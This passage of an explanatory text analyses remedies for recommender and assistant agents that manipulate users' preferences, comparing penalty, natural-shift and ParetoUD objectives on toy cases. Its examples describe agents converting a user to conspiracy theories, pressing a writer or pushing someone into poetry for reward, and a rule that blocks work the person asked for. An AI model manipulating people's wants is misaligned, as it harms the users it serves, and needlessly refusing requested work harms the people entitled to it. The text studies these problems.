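| Looks ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender's items were worth about 30% less by users' current preferences, the usual measure of engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company might disagree. The sum rose partly because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The second column is more informative. It shows that without the penalty, users ended up with items worth almost nothing by their starting preferences.

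The result held when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users. Measured by the users' true preferences, the penalised version scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one 3.36. The model's estimates were less reliable. Its estimate for one unpenalised recommender was 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, though its estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly. Real users may change in more complicated ways than simulated ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate.

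This penalty does not protect Nadia, because it compares the values that different preferences give to what happened, not the preferences themselves. If the driven Nadia and the original Nadia both value a chapter at 1, pressing her raises all three terms from 5 to 8.1. The penalty does deter the agent from converting Bob. Over three steps with equal weights, converting him earns 100 − 300 − 300 = −500, while leaving him alone earns 90. So the penalty works against an agent that gains by making someone easier to please, which is the problem it was designed for. An agent with the starting-reward objective gains in other ways.

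Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note that other measures of distance could replace theirs. A measure that directly compared wants would in effect penalize the agent for each week in which Nadia is driven. Over ten weeks, the agent would no longer press her if that penalty exceeded about 0.34 of a chapter a week.

### Scoring by the wants she would have had

A related remedy drops current wants from the score altogether and uses the wants the person would have had without the agent. Carroll and colleagues call it "natural shifts reward". Each step scores

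Σ over θ of P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

This remedy scores the agent on an average of the person's possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each would be at that step if the agent did nothing. The score can follow changes that would have happened anyway, but the agent can't choose them. Recording Nadia's wants again every few weeks would be simpler, but the agent would still have its original incentive to change them, because it could make her driven before the second recording.

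The remedy works when Bob starts out believing in conspiracy theories. Left alone, he would stop believing them after one step, so from then on the agent is scored on his natural reward function. The agent therefore shows him one last theory and stops.

Scoring the agent by what the person would have wanted without it doesn't remove the incentive in Nadia's case. She would have stayed as she is, so the score is identical to the starting-reward score, and pressing her still earns 8.1. The remedy also fails for Derek. Without encouragement he never becomes a poet and never learns to hate it, so his ambitious wants still determine the score at every step, and the agent pushes him into poetry. Carroll and colleagues add that under this remedy the agent gets no credit for helping someone develop better wants than they would have reached alone.

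Even reward lock-in can survive when nobody knows how the person would have changed. Suppose that Nadia gives a chapter 0 once she has lost interest. A chapter then counts in proportion to the probability that she would still have wanted it that week. Making her desire permanent scores

0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 2.76

and leaving her free scores

0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … + 0.9¹⁸) ≈ 2.31.

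If the agent leaves her free, the risk that she loses interest both makes later chapters less likely and reduces the value of those that get written. The agent therefore still does best to persuade her. An agent with the penalty for preference shifts also does best to persuade her, since each of its three terms favours persuasion here.

A more precise rule would score each chapter by whether Nadia herself would still have wanted it. Leaving her free would then score 3.26 and persuading her 2.76, so the agent would leave her free. But the developers would have to know whether she would have changed her mind, not just how often people like her do.

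### Giving every version of the person a veto

The remedies so far either try to remove the incentive to influence or choose one set of wants to judge it by. Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that allows influence if every version of the person approves. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ(π) is the total that the policy would earn on average if R_θ scored every step, and Θ contains all the wants that the person could reach under some policy. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every version of the person and better for one. They call the combined rule ParetoUD.

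This remedy often rules out every action because a single objection is enough to reject a policy. Before his conversion, Bob scores each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, so every policy that includes one fails, however much the converted Bob would enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues list inaction as the result in four of their five examples. The exception is Charlie, whose agent may raise his target for drinking water.

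The rule can block work that the person asked for. Suppose that Nadia, once she has lost interest in the book, would regard each further chapter as a nuisance worth −1, and that inaction means writing nothing. Any policy that produces chapters is then worse than inaction for that possible Nadia, so the rule forbids even the first chapter, although the present Nadia wants it. The rule also becomes stricter as agents become more persuasive, because they can bring about more versions of the person, and each version has a veto. Carroll and colleagues say that if the rule allows nothing, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system.

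In other cases the rule offers no protection. If the driven Nadia and the original Nadia both assign a reward of 1 to each chapter and 0 to everything else, both prefer 8.1 chapters to 5, so the rule allows the agent to press her. Pareto efficiency then rules out leaving her alone, because pressing is better for both of them. If the original Nadia objected strongly enough to veto the pressure, an agent with the starting-reward objective would already leave her alone. The veto therefore adds protection only when some other version of the person objects, as Derek does once he has become a poet. It is less likely to block influence that also removes the person's objections to it.

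### Bob and Diana

All these rules take as input the possible states and wants, the available acts, the transition probabilities and the reward functions. Carroll and colleagues argue that this input may not be enough to distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence. Their examples of Bob and of Diana, whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, have identical numbers, so a rule that uses only this input must treat them alike. Under real-time reward, the system converts Bob and nudges Diana over three or more steps, while under ParetoUD it does neither. Each of the eight objectives they compare recommends the same act in both cases. No single rule of this kind can make the trainer nudge Diana and the other system leave Bob alone.

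The argument requires only that the right answer could differ between the two cases. It doesn't assume that nudging Diana is right. She may have good reason to want peace, and a trainer that overrides her could be paternalistic.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description of the two cases. If it matters that conspiracy theories are false, or that Diana has long wanted to be fit, the model should include those facts, and the cases would then no longer match. But Carroll and colleagues argue that developers will find it very hard to include everything relevant, or to elicit it from people as rewards. Being tired, misinformed or in a bad mood affects the feedback people give, so two situations that call for opposite treatment could easily produce the same learned reward values. They add that the values might match even if developers somehow had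 each person's true reward functions, especially if there is no common scale for comparing different people, or the same person at different times.

The reply is right that a richer description can separate Bob from Diana. Developers could, for example, record whether the person knew what the system was trying to do, which would also separate the open version of Nadia's week from the covert one. But a rule would use that information only if someone had decided that being informed matters, and how much. Carroll and colleagues grant that this decision is easy in a single simple case, where a designer can pick whatever objective gives the desired result. It is much harder for a social media system that may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics, because one objective has to give acceptable results for all of them.

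### The remedies side by side

The table applies each remedy to both versions of Nadia's project over ten weeks. It assumes that she gives 1 for a chapter whenever she wants the book and, unless stated otherwise, 0 once she has lost interest.

| Remedy | When Nadia writes | When Nadia can cancel | What it misses or gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for influence | Leaves her alone if the charge is above 3.1 | Leaves her free if the charge is above 1.24 | The charge must be known and must grow with the horizon; acts that nobody listed go free |
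| Shorten the horizon | Leaves her alone if it looks at most two weeks ahead | Leaves her free if it looks at most five weeks ahead | Loses useful planning; influence that pays at once remains |
| Short horizon with an overseer's approval | Leaves her alone if the overseer credits pressing with less than 0.5 | Leaves her free if the overseer credits persuasion with less than 0.5 | Depends on an overseer who recognises influence and whom the agent can't change |
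| Allow no effect on wants | Leaves her alone | Leaves her free | Blocks influence she would welcome, and helpful acts that also change her |
| Path-specific objective | Leaves her alone | Leaves her free | By-products remain; requires a simulator or strong assumptions |
| Penalise preference shifts, as measured by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues | Presses her | Makes her desire permanent | Misses changes that leave the value of a chapter the same; reduces engagement |
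| Score by the wants she would have had | Presses her | Makes her desire permanent | Derek still becomes a poet; no credit for helping someone's wants improve |
| ParetoUD | Presses her | Makes her desire permanent, or writes nothing if a Nadia without interest would mind the chapters | Often allows only inaction; no protection if no version of her objects |
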